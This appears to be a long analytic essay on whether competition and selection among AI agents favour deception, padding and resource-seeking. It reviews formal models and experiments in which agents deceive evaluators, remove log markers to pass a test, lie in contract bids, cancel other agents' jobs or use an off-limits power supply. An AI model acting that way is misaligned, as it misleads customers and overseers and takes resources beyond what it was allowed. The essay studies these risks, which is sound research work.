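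Suppose some AI agents pad their work by running unnecessary steps and charging for them. In each round of sales, padding increases an agent's growth by 10% relative to an honest agent if nobody notices, and reduces it by 40% if customers catch it. If $p$ is the chance of being caught, padding pays when

$$0.10\,(1-p) > 0.40\,p,$$

which means when $p$ is less than 20%.

Now suppose some agents pad obviously and others pad subtly. Customers catch obvious padding half the time, so agents that use it grow 15% less than honest ones in each round. Customers catch subtle padding 5% of the time, so agents that use it grow 7.5% more than honest ones. If 90% of agents are honest at the start, 9% pad obviously and 1% pad subtly, the population changes as follows.

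| Round | Honest | Obvious padding | Subtle padding | Agents caught per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 95.9% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 91.1% | 0.1% | 8.9% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 70.8% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 1.5% |

Domestication works for the first ten rounds. Customers punish padding, and the share of agents that pad falls from 10% to about 4%. By round 30 padding is nearly as common as it was at the start, but customers catch about a tenth as many agents as they did then, so the problem appears to have almost gone. By round 50 nearly three in ten agents are padding, and customers still catch fewer than they did at the start.

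The example bears on a challenge from Boudry and Friederich. They argue that an AI which hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian story would need deception to build up over many generations without provoking an effective response, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect this. In the example, no agent hides anything on purpose. Some padding happens to be harder to see, and it survives because vigilant customers remove the padding they can see more easily. Customers then catch fewer agents, so they don't respond more strongly.

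The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If better auditing raised the chance of catching subtle padding to more than 20%, that habit would decline too. The example also assumes that agents inherit the exact habit and that no developer trains it out. Fifty rounds would take a long time if each round were a new generation of models, but much less time if companies constantly adjusted their agents' instructions and copied the versions that earned most.

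Boudry argues that AI companies retrain their models when they find deceptive behaviour, and he cites a claim by the writer Will Rinehart that competition has led to models scoring better on tests of alignment. This is evidence that developers select against the misbehaviour they find. But the agents in the table would also have earned better scores for thirty rounds, so we can't tell from better scores whether misbehaviour has become rarer or only harder to detect.

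### Evidence that would separate the two sides

Much of the available evidence fits both views. A breeder would produce polite, obedient models, but so would selection for appearances. A single case of an AI deceiving people in a test doesn't settle much either. Boudry can explain it as imitation of human stories about deceptive machines, and even if he is wrong, one case doesn't show that deception is spreading because competition favours it.

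A better test would give several generations of models pairs of jobs that differ only in how easily the customer can check the work. Models that people have selected for being useful should behave much the same in both jobs. If people have instead selected models for appearing useful, the models should pad or bluff more when the work is hard to check, and this difference should grow from one generation to the next. It should also be larger in the models that attract more money, because a difference unrelated to sales could just come from a flaw in how developers train all their models.

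Scandals would also provide evidence. Suppose journalists reveal that a popular agent overcharges, and its developer retrains it. On the domestication view, the next version should also stop overcharging in ways the journalists never mentioned. If it stops using only the publicised method and finds others, the developer has selected for not getting caught.

Hendrycks's claim about constraints needs to be tested against sales data. Researchers could compare agents that are similar in price and accuracy but differ in how strictly they follow the law or their users' instructions. He predicts that the less strict agents will gain customers. If businesses instead pay more for agents they can trust, as passengers do for safe airlines, one of the main steps in his argument fails. The result may differ between a hospital, which bears the consequences of an agent's mistakes, and a spammer, who doesn't.

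Most of these comparisons require knowing which systems descend from which. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter responding to the PNAS paper, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that developers of high-impact agents keep ancestry records covering the main model, instructions, stored memories, tools and merged models. Researchers could combine these records with sales figures to estimate both terms of the Price equation.

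Rana and Singh also list five things that regulators should check to see whether a breeder scenario is becoming an ecosystem:

- whether a system can create copies of itself
- whether changes to its instructions, memory or code persist in later versions
- what produces those changes
- what rewards some versions over others
- what access the system has to the outside world, such as the internet or rented computers

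A commercial agent could meet the middle three conditions while its developer still made every decision about copying it. If it could also rent a server and start a new copy of itself there without asking anyone, even Boudry and Friederich would no longer call it domesticated.

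## What do mathematical models of AI selection predict?

Harris models a possible future in which people no longer design AI systems but still decide how much compute they get. Each program designs its own successors. People still act as breeders, as in the domestication argument, but they can choose only among the successors that earlier programs propose.

The possible programs form a tree with one program at the root. Each branch leads from a program to one it might design, and no branch leads back. Harris uses a tree because an AI could design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it, whereas biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. Each branch has a probability that depends only on the parent program's code and hardware, so people can't change it. People control only fitness, the compute they allocate to a program's descendants. If a program has a fitness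 of 2, its immediate successors together get twice the compute it had.

### Success over many generations

A successful program can have unsuccessful descendants. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Each starts with one unit of compute. After one generation, A's line has three times as much compute as B's, but B's line is ahead by the fifth generation, and after ten generations it has 512 units to A's 115.

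Harris measures this kind of long-run success with the lineage exponent. If $Z_n(s)$ is the total compute of program $n$'s descendants after $s$ generations, starting from one unit, its lineage exponent is

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}.$$

A lineage's exponent is the average factor by which it multiplies its compute each generation, 1.5 for A and 2 for B. A lineage dies out, meaning its share of all compute shrinks to nothing, if its exponent is lower than the root's. A program's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because its descendants' compute also counts toward the ancestor's lineage.

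The assumptions so far don't guarantee that fitness will rise. If the tree is a single line in which every program designs one successor worse than itself, fitness can fall to zero because people have nothing better to choose. In biology, Ronald Fisher's theorem states that selection never lowers average fitness. The theorem follows from the Price equation only when offspring inherit their parents' fitness unchanged, which need not be true of programs that design their successors.

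Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value if reachable fitness has a ceiling and every program has at least some fixed probability, $\eta$, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces more copies of itself. For example, suppose a tenth of the offspring of a program with a fitness of 2 are locked copies, and the rest have a fitness of 1 and never produce anything fitter. The locked copies' compute doubles every generation while the others' doesn't grow, so ten generations later the locked copies have 99% of the compute.

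Developers can do something similar by keeping a model's weights and going back to them if the next model disappoints. But a locked copy never designs anything new, and in the long run locked copies hold almost all the compute, so Harris's theorem describes a process that by then produces almost no new designs. If fitness has no upper limit, useless programs can keep appearing in large numbers, because each new fittest program may outgrow everything before it and still produce mostly failures. The theorem also doesn't give a timescale.

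### When deceiving evaluators pays

Harris then divides fitness into a part that a program earns through real capability, $f_C$, and a part that it earns by deceiving the people who evaluate it, $f_D$:

$$f = f_C + f_D.$$

If the locking condition holds and fitness has a ceiling, capability and deception both converge to their highest reachable values, because total fitness can't reach its maximum while either is below its own. Harris assumes that the two are independent, so any level of capability can occur with any level of deception.

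A simpler example illustrates the process with four types of program that only copy themselves. Each program is either weak or capable, and either deceptive or not. Weak programs score 1.0 for capability and capable ones score 1.5. Deception adds 0.3 to either score. At the start, half the programs are capable and a tenth are deceptive.

| Program type | Fitness | Share at start | After 10 generations | After 20 | After 30 |
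|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, honest | 1.0 | 45.0% | 1.0% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| Capable, honest | 1.5 | 45.0% | 57.7% | 19.0% | 3.7% |
| Weak, deceptive | 1.3 | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% | <0.1% |
| Capable, deceptive | 1.8 | 5.0% | 39.7% | 80.9% | 96.3% |

The share of honest, capable programs grows for the first five generations, then shrinks as capable, deceptive programs replace them. By the tenth generation, nearly all programs are capable, and the share of deceptive programs has risen from 10% to 41%. A customer who noticed only that the programs were improving would miss the rise in deception.

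The same mathematics applies to any trait that brings in compute without reducing capability, so it is a formal version of the model-level claim. Like the informal version, it assumes that the trait increases fitness. Harris makes this assumption about deception, and Boudry denies that it holds for deployed language models. The result also depends on deception being independent of capability. If deception lowered a capable program's capability by 0.4, its fitness would be 1.4, and it would lose to the honest program, whose fitness is 1.5.

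Harris leaves out communication between AIs, any strategic response to being evaluated, and the copying across lineages that is common among real developers. His main results concern how compute is divided among programs, so they don't bear on the claim that developers together gather more and more compute.

He says that if no single program can do unlimited damage, the average benefit to people settles at whatever is typical of the fittest programs. But he says high average fitness doesn't protect people if one bad program can cause a catastrophe, because a rare failure can outweigh everything else.

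### Would objective tests help?

As a remedy, Harris proposes allocating compute by performance on a well-defined computational task, without human judgement. In the example above, deception would then add nothing to fitness, so honest programs would still outnumber deceptive ones nine to one after 30 generations. The remedy would stop deception from spreading but wouldn't remove existing deceptive programs.

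Harris accepts that programs could still exploit an objective test by scoring well without doing what the test is meant to measure. This has already happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the experimental system that improves coding agents. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how one of the system's agents got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the log markers that the test relied on. This hid a fault from the people running the system, even though the agent didn't have to charm or mislead anyone.

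*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* shows how a purely mechanical score can spread harmful traits. Its simulated models hold "beliefs", each of which affects both the model's test score and its real value to the world. In one version these two effects are unrelated, so about a quarter of the beliefs at the start are harmful but raise the score. After repeated selection by test score, that share rises to about 35%. When the two effects match perfectly, no harmful belief raises the score. Replacing human judges with a test therefore helps only if the test tracks what people want.

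Results from Lo and Zhao, who study finance and evolution at MIT, suggest that the market could take a very long time to expose a bad test. In their model, one action succeeds in, say, 60% of generations and another succeeds in the rest, and a lineage grows fastest if 60% of its members take the first action. An agent generates variants of itself, keeps the one its evaluator rates highest, and learns from it. If the evaluator's target is mistakenly set at 55%, generating more variants only brings the agent to 55% sooner.

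Selection on real results can correct a wrong target if some lineage has kept the right behaviour. But a small error slows growth only slightly, so the correct lineage spreads slowly. With the paper's example settings and one variant per generation, the agent's shortfall against the wrong target shrinks tenfold about every three generations, while the population's shortfall against the right target takes about 226 generations to shrink as much. Searching harder for improvements would widen this gap, so developers can't count on competition to fix their tests.

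### Why would selection favour helping people?

In Harris's model, people allocate compute to programs, but the programs' effects on people don't change how much compute people can allocate. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, includes this feedback from programs to people. It relies on the idea that a lineage can benefit when its members don't all behave the same way.

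*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a simple model in which copies of an AI agent must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%, and only copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce. A copy that always does the task has the best individual odds, but a lineage in which every copy does so dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. The lineage that grows fastest has 80% of its copies do the task and 20% obey the rule. Developers who selected agents in a test environment that rewarded only the task would favour the lineage that always does the task, even though it would die out once the rule was rewarded.

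In the coevolution model, each individual is an AI instance, defined as enough compute to run one copy of a standard model. A lineage is a set of instances that inherit the same policy, such as a model family. An aligned instance spends a fraction $c$ of its resources on a service to people, such as public health. A self-directed instance spends all its resources on producing more instances like itself. This is resource-seeking whether or not the instance plans it. In a normal training cycle, a self-directed instance has $m$ successors and an aligned one has $m(1-c)$.

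In each cycle, however, there is a probability $p$ that a shared failure hits every instance in the lineage at once. This could be a fault in the weights they share, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. Each instance then has $h_A$ successors through the lineage's own recovery, and another $h_H$ if people restore it. People restore an aligned instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$, so $s$ measures their accuracy. At $s = 1/2$ they treat both kinds alike, and at $s = 1$ they make no mistakes.

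Benefits to people in general give no competitive advantage to the lineage that provides them. If aligned instances make people so much healthier and richer that they repair every data centre faster, self-directed lineages gain just as much from the repairs without spending resources on helping people. If that help uses 10% of an instance's resources, a fully aligned lineage falls to 35% of the size of an equal self-directed rival after ten normal cycles, however large the benefit to people. The paper opens with Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them, but in this model dependence alone doesn't produce kindness.

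Selection can favor partial alignment if people help only aligned instances. Suppose people restore only those instances after a shared failure, and no lineage can recover by itself. A fully self-directed lineage dies out at the first shared failure, while a fully aligned one loses some growth in every cycle. Growth is highest when a share $p/c$ of instances is aligned, where $p$ is the probability of a shared failure in each cycle and $c$ is the fraction by which alignment reduces an instance's growth. If failures occur in 2% of cycles and alignment reduces growth by 10%, that share is 20%.

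When people make mistakes and lineages can partly recover alone, the share of aligned instances that selection favours is

$$f_A^* = \frac{p}{c} \;-\; (1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{2s-1} \;-\; \frac{1-p}{2s-1}\cdot\frac{h_A}{h_H},$$

or 0 or 1 if the formula goes outside that range. The second term is the help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the third is the lineage's ability to recover without people. Both make alignment less valuable as insurance. Selection favours some alignment only if people's accuracy is above

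$$s_{\min} = \frac{(1-p)\,c\,(1+h_A/h_H)+p}{(1-p)\,c+2p},$$

or, equivalently, if the lineage's own recovery, as a fraction of what people provide, is below

$$h_{\max} = \frac{(2s-1)\,p}{(1-p)\,c}-(1-s).$$

With the same 2% and 10% values, people need to be about 85.5% accurate even if the lineage can't recover at all without them. Even perfect accuracy isn't enough once the lineage's own recovery reaches about 20% of what people provide. The table shows the aligned share that selection favours at values in between.

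| Accuracy of targeting | No recovery without people | Own recovery 10% of human help | Own recovery 20% of human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.0% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures apply when people help only after failures. If people also reward aligned instances in normal cycles, with a bonus worth a fraction $B$ of a normal cycle's output, selection favours full alignment whenever $(2s-1)B \ge c$. At 90% accuracy, a 12.5% bonus is enough to offset a 10% loss of output. This case looks closer to commercial AI than the one where people help only after failures, because customers pay for useful work every day. It is also the most favourable result for Boudry and Friederich's position, as long as customers can tell which instances are aligned.

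### How the incentive can disappear

Growth in the AI population can dilute the human help that makes selection favour alignment. If people can provide only a fixed total amount of restoration after each failure, each instance gets less as the population grows, and the lineage's own recovery becomes larger relative to that help. If that recovery starts at 1% of what people provide, even perfectly targeted help stops favouring alignment once the population has grown about 20-fold. This would take a little over three years if the population grew 2.6-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for growth in the world's AI computing capacity.

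The loss is permanent only if AI can keep growing without human help. Whether it is permanent also depends on the kind of help people give. Technicians have limited time, but a software patch can repair every copy of a model at once. Lo and Zhao treat restoration as unlimited in this way elsewhere in their paper, so it isn't diluted as AI grows.

A lineage can also use resources for its own recovery, for instance through backup systems. Selection then favours whichever of alignment or self-reliance gives more protection for the same resources, and eliminates the other. Alignment could therefore disappear abruptly when backup technology improves, without a gradual decline as warning.

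Targeting also depends on people making the effort to find out which instances behaved well. If everyone shares the benefits of better-behaved AI, people who don't check do better than those who do, and checking dies out. Even if checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking survives only if enough people already do it. With the numbers above, if checkers are always right and everyone else helps at random, more than 71% of people must check before selection favours any alignment, and below that level checkers get nothing for their effort.

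In the paper's model, checking declines over human generations of 25 to 30 years because the population of people who check grows more slowly. That decline is far too slow to matter on the timescale of AI development. But companies that buy AI agents face much the same incentive to stop checking, and they can cancel an audit in an afternoon. Unlike the people in the model, though, a company that catches its own agent overcharging keeps the money it saves.

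### When penalties reward appearances

Instead of rewarding aligned instances, people could punish self-directed ones by withholding compute from instances that fail an evaluation. Lo and Zhao compare four types of instance under this penalty. Self-directed instances behave as before, and compliant ones spend 10% of their resources on actually helping people. A third type spends 15% on looking aligned to evaluators, and a fourth spends 20% on replicating through channels that people don't control. Evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant instances 10% of the time, but they never catch the other two types.

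The table shows how fast each type grows relative to an unpunished self-directed instance. The penalty is the fraction of successors an instance loses when evaluators judge it self-directed.

| Type | 10% penalty | 30% penalty | 90% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Looks aligned | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escapes control | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

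Self-directed instances grow fastest when the penalty is below about 12%, and compliant instances grow fastest when it is between about 12% and 56%. Above that, instances that only look aligned grow faster than compliant ones, because evaluators mistakenly penalize a tenth of compliant instances and the penalty is now severe.

In this model, more accurate evaluation works better than harsher punishment. If evaluators make mistakes only 5% of the time, compliant instances stay narrowly ahead even when the penalty is total, at 0.855 against 0.850. But if looking aligned slowed growth less than being aligned, no penalty would make compliance the fastest-growing policy.

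Alignment that depends on penalties also fades when the penalties end. Suppose people go back to helping all instances equally, and full alignment makes a lineage shrink by 5% per training cycle relative to a self-directed one. After 50 cycles, the aligned lineage's relative size would be about 8% of what it was.

### From less alignment to human decline

The coevolution model also includes the human population, so it bears on the harm claim as well as the model-level claim. Aligned activity speeds that population's growth and self-directed activity slows it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the two effects are equally strong and have no upper limit, at least half of all AI activity must be aligned to prevent human decline in the long run. In the example above, help after failures keeps at most 20% of activity aligned, so people die out if AI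 can outgrow them without their help.

If AI can't recover without people, it can't eliminate them, because as their number falls, AI gets less help after failures, so the AI population shrinks and the human population recovers. Between these cases, the result can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations in which AI could recover alone. All had the same settings and starting point, and only the timing of shared failures differed. In 52% of them, alignment reached a level that let the human population keep growing. In one of the others, few failures occurred early, so AI became abundant too soon and the human population declined toward zero.

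Lo and Zhao's model assumes that self-directed AI reduces human population growth, without explaining how it would take people's land, food or energy. No one has measured how often a failure would wipe out every copy of an AI model that people didn't restore. When Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of settings from ranges they considered illustrative, alignment was high enough to sustain people in 2.4% of them. With a 20% bonus for aligned work, the figure was 36%. These percentages aren't forecasts, but the difference suggests that ordinary payment for good behaviour matters more than restoring models after disasters. The model doesn't include companies, so it isn't evidence for or against the industry-level claim.

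The assumption most at odds with current AI may be that instances in a lineage act independently. Copies of a model have the same weights and may well all do the same thing in the same situation, so the lineage couldn't reduce its risk by having only some of them help people. An appendix covers the extreme case, in which all copies always act alike and selection favours either full alignment or none. If failures occur in 2% of cycles, alignment carries a 10% penalty and people help only after failures, full alignment wins only if people's targeting is at least 99.4% accurate. Even with perfect targeting, the lineage's own ability to recover must be below 0.6% of what people provide.

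## What have experiments with competing AI systems found?

The mathematical models are built on assumptions about which traits attract resources. Pilgrim and colleagues instead used a simulated market to determine this. Each of their populations had 20 agents, all running the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

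Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 a round for submitting any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for each wrong answer. The other had no such fine but charged them one unit for each token they wrote. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The request to Claude didn't mention the market.

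A third, neutral condition had no money. Two agents left at random each round, and their replacements descended from randomly chosen survivors. This kept variation and heredity but removed any link between behaviour and survival. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
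|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The two markets were about equally harsh at first. In the market with fines, an agent makes money only if it is right more than 80% of the time, so an agent with 37% accuracy loses about 215 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth. In the market that charges for tokens, an agent that writes 309 tokens loses 209 units a round and also goes bankrupt in the fifth. By the last round, the average agent facing fines was making about 70 units a round. The average agent paying for tokens was still losing 60, so that market had not yet eliminated all the agents that wrote too many tokens to make money.

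Accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but Claude may also tend to make prompts more elaborate whenever it rewrites them, which would be transmission in the Price equation. Selection therefore can't be credited with the whole rise from 37% to 94%. Comparing 94% with the neutral condition's 67% is a better test of selection's effect, and that gap is unlikely to be chance. The token market provides stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy and token use both fell there but drifted upward in the neutral condition.

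Accuracy collapsed in the token market, which shows that a market can change a trait it does not directly reward or penalize. Claude is much more likely to get a long multiplication right if it writes out the steps, but agents that did so went bankrupt. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. The correlation was almost as high in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model and not from either market.

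### Selection without strategy

Since the agents had no feedback or memory, none could have worked out that brevity was an advantage. The underlying model stayed the same throughout, and only the mix of prompts in the population changed. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. The token-market agents' prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", although no one had asked Claude to save tokens.

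This is good evidence that a market can shape AI behaviour above the level of the individual agent, but it isn't evidence of resource-seeking. The agents could not acquire compute or win extra work, and they became thriftier in the market that put a price on compute. Token use rose by 42% in the market with fines, but it also rose by 24% in the neutral condition, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

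The results suggest when using more compute would be profitable. Suppose customers pay only for correct answers and agents pay for their own tokens. An agent like the average survivor of the market with fines uses 283 more tokens than one from the token market, and its accuracy is 84 percentage points higher. It therefore earns more whenever a correct answer sells for more than the price of about 340 tokens. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets that price both traits, but haven't yet done so.

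They also compare the agents that survived in the token market to the selfish AI that Hendrycks describes, because they stayed in business while giving customers almost nothing of value. The agents could do this because the market paid for any answer at all. Real customers can easily check arithmetic and would leave, so the comparison is more worrying for work that customers can't or don't check.

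### Training on approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied an audience that could compare messages but not check them. Two small open-weights models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two messages about each subject, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini said which they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model to imitate the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

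After the second kind of training, Llama's pitches beat the untrained model's about 56% of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of comparisons, and the share containing disinformation rose much more, from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

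The paper's summary oversimplifies this trade-off by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

A check with human readers supports the gains in persuasiveness. People preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. It is less clear that the misleading messages won because they were misleading. With the first training method, Qwen's sales pitches hardly became more persuasive, yet the share that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore have been a side effect of training and brought no competitive benefit.

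These results still weaken Boudry's argument that language models lack the feedback that makes deceptive wings spread through a moth population, because this training rewards whatever wins over an audience, whether or not it is true. However, El and Zou trained one model at a time and did not simulate a population in which some models received funding and others disappeared.

### Rewriting the sales pitch

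*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models in contests for contracts. Each of the 50 scenarios had a client's request and two bidders with private profiles that listed their real abilities, costs and schedules. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said. It also played an auditor, who could read the profiles and count the false claims. After a contest, a bidder reviewed it, rewrote its own instructions and bid again.

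When the instructions didn't mention deception, this single revision raised GPT-5's win rate from 6% to 48%. The share of its turns containing something deceptive rose from 64% to 78%. All six models in the study won more often and had more deceptive turns after revising.

But the bidders were already lying before any revision, with at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions, depending on the model. Competition made the lying worse, but the experiment can't explain how it began.

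Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can displace it. Testing that would take a population and many generations, but they ran only one revision and didn't replace losers. Their results also complicate the claim, because Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest when they guided it to prioritise honesty as it revised, far more than it won without guidance. However, the auditor still counted more than five false claims per session, so this isn't clear evidence that honesty wins contests either.

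The finding most relevant to the selection argument may be that deceptive instructions also worked in unfamiliar settings. After guidance toward deception in one scenario, Gemini and Qwen3-Max won every contest in nine new scenarios. Qwen3-Max won only 67% after guidance toward honesty. A behavior that works in many markets is more likely to keep working after developers copy it into new products.

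Unlike the agents in the arithmetic markets, the bidders had information about their losses and reasoned about how to win. They improved through deliberate revision, so their improvement is weak evidence of what competition would do without goal-directed agents.

### When the richest survive

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, selected agents by wealth. Twelve agents started with 10 units each. In every round, half of them could give away part of their holdings, and the recipients got double the amount. No two agents met more than once, but donors could see how generous their partner had recently been. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations.

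Hoarding spread in GPT-4o populations, as might be expected when giving makes the donor poorer. One strategy from the first generation opened with a gift of 20%, and one from the tenth opened with 6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations usually became more generous and much richer. In examples from the same two generations, the opening gift rose from 40% to 62%. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little.

Even with Claude, cooperation failed to develop in two of the five runs. The first generation in those runs gave away an average of 44% and 47% of its holdings, compared with 50% or more in the three runs where cooperation developed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population ends up hoarding if its initial generosity is below some threshold, but five runs are too few to establish this.

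These models are long out of date, but the experiment shows why selection for wealth may not produce hoarders. If agents reward partners who have been generous in the past, an agent can get richer by giving than by hoarding. Similarly, an AI developer might attract customers by sharing its tools.

However, selection may not have caused the changes. The experiment had no neutral condition, and Claude's new strategies were often more generous than the ones they were based on, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. In the most successful Claude run, selection favoured the more generous agents in only six of the ten generations. The agents were also told that the richest half would survive, so their strategies could take this into account.

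### Sharing a compute budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether agents would take compute from one another. Between four and 16 researchers each had an agent that ran their jobs overnight, and the agents shared a token budget that was too small for everyone. Any agent could cancel or shrink another's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents did this without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did it.

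Current models therefore differ in how readily they take compute from others, and the model-level claim requires this kind of variation. Agents also usually completed more valuable work in runs with these takeovers than in runs of the same scenario without them. A company that kept whichever team of agents produced the most might favour takeovers without meaning to.

That inference is shaky because agents have to act to interfere, and inactivity was a major problem. In groups of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents took some action. In groups of 16, only 10% and 25% did. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could send messages and 7% when they couldn't, compared with 64% for a single agent serving everyone. Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own improved the results of Claude teams of every size, so the teams probably did poorly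 partly because no agent took responsibility for setting priorities.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes another way agents can waste resources. Nine agents had to choose between two services, one of which had recently recovered after reporting no capacity. They had the same information and couldn't see one another's choices. When all nine chose the recovered service, the other went unused, and the group completed fewer jobs than it would have by choosing at random with the best odds.

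These failures count against the idea that AI agents automatically take whatever is available. But they don't show restraint, because the agents were bad at coordinating, not reluctant to take more. In a simulation in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), four agents were running low on power. When their shared battery ran out, all four switched to an off-limits supply and drew from it for the rest of the run. They did this because they reasoned that they needed power to survive, not because of selection.

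### Turn-taking against hoarding

Tournaments between strategies for dividing scarce resources provide more direct evidence against hoarding. *why we might freely relinquish our autonomy to ai*, an online summary of the study *The Prices of Autonomy in Resource Division*, reports that the best strategy was to take turns, recording who had given way to whom and giving priority to the players who were owed the most. Hoarding strategies backfired against it.

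*MAD Chairs* (Santos-Lang and Homan, 2025) analyses a simple game with more players than chairs, in which a player wins a round by choosing a chair that nobody else chooses. With five players and four chairs, at most three can win. The players could form a caste system, in which the same three win every round and the other two always choose the same chair. If they take turns instead, each wins 60% of rounds.

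Santos-Lang and Homan prove that if players can choose only between taking turns and following a caste system, and they switch whenever that improves their long-run results, everyone ends up taking turns. The lowest-ranked player in a caste system always loses, so it has a reason to switch. Losers can also threaten winners, because a loser who sits in a winner's chair makes both of them lose.

The proof doesn't cover coalitions, which can do better by shutting other players out. Suppose four players secretly agree each round on who takes which of the four chairs. Each outsider can spoil only one chair, so the coalition's members win the rest. The table compares their chance of winning with the chance they would have by taking turns.

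| Total players | Everyone takes turns | Coalition of four excludes the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 75% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 43% | 25% |

Excluding others helps a coalition when there are few outsiders and hurts it when there are many. Taking turns can work better than even the coalition in the first row if the player whose turn it is to lose agrees to stand aside. Four of the five players then win each round, so each player has an 80% chance of winning.

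Developers competing for compute differ from these players more fundamentally because a developer's success can pay for more chips, whereas winning a chair in one round doesn't help a player win the next. A developer can also keep rivals out of its data centres. The results are therefore more relevant to AI agents that repeatedly share a road or a booking system than to the growth of the AI industry.

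### The missing experiment

None of these experiments both lets funding determine which agents have successors and lets the agents gather more resources than their work requires. A direct test of the model-level claim would need both conditions.

Researchers could replace the sums in the arithmetic markets with paid jobs such as analysing data. Each agent could rent extra servers, ask its customer for a larger budget or claim unused compute from a common pool, although none of the jobs would need these extra resources. Altered copies of the agents' prompts would enter the next round, with more copies for agents that brought in more revenue. As before, the agents would not know this rule.

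The main outcome would be the amount of compute and money that agents acquired beyond what their jobs required. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, similarly classes an action as power-seeking if its main aim is control, influence or resources beyond what short-term survival needs, and as self-preservation if its aim is to avoid an imminent loss. But a test of selection should count the surplus regardless of the agent's aim.

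A neutral condition with random funding would show how much the surplus grows just from how Claude or another model rewrites prompts. Researchers would also need to compare agents of equal accuracy, because acquiring compute might spread only because accurate agents happen to do more of it. They would need many more than ten runs, since ten were too few to tell whether the 29-point rise in the neutral condition was due to chance.

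In half of the markets, customers could see an itemised bill. Hendrycks's argument suggests that surplus acquisition should spread when it helps agents bring in revenue. Boudry and Friederich would expect customers' choices to eliminate it when customers can see it and object to it. If thrifty agents outcompeted the others whether or not customers could see the bill, that would be evidence against the model-level claim, at least for that kind of work.

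At the end, researchers could move the surviving agents to a market where extra resources earned nothing and tell them so. Agents that had been acquiring resources as part of a plan to earn more should stop, while agents that had inherited the habit might continue. Changing only the prompts between generations would be fairly cheap, since Vallinder and Hughes spent about $10 on each Claude run. Retraining the models would cost more but would be closer to what developers do, and El and Zou have already shown that small models can learn from a simulated market this way.

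## Is selection among a few companies strong enough to matter?

In the arithmetic markets, agents could go bankrupt within five rounds, and altered copies of their rivals took their places. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, and they rarely close or spin off new companies. Selection among them could exist but be too weak to change much.

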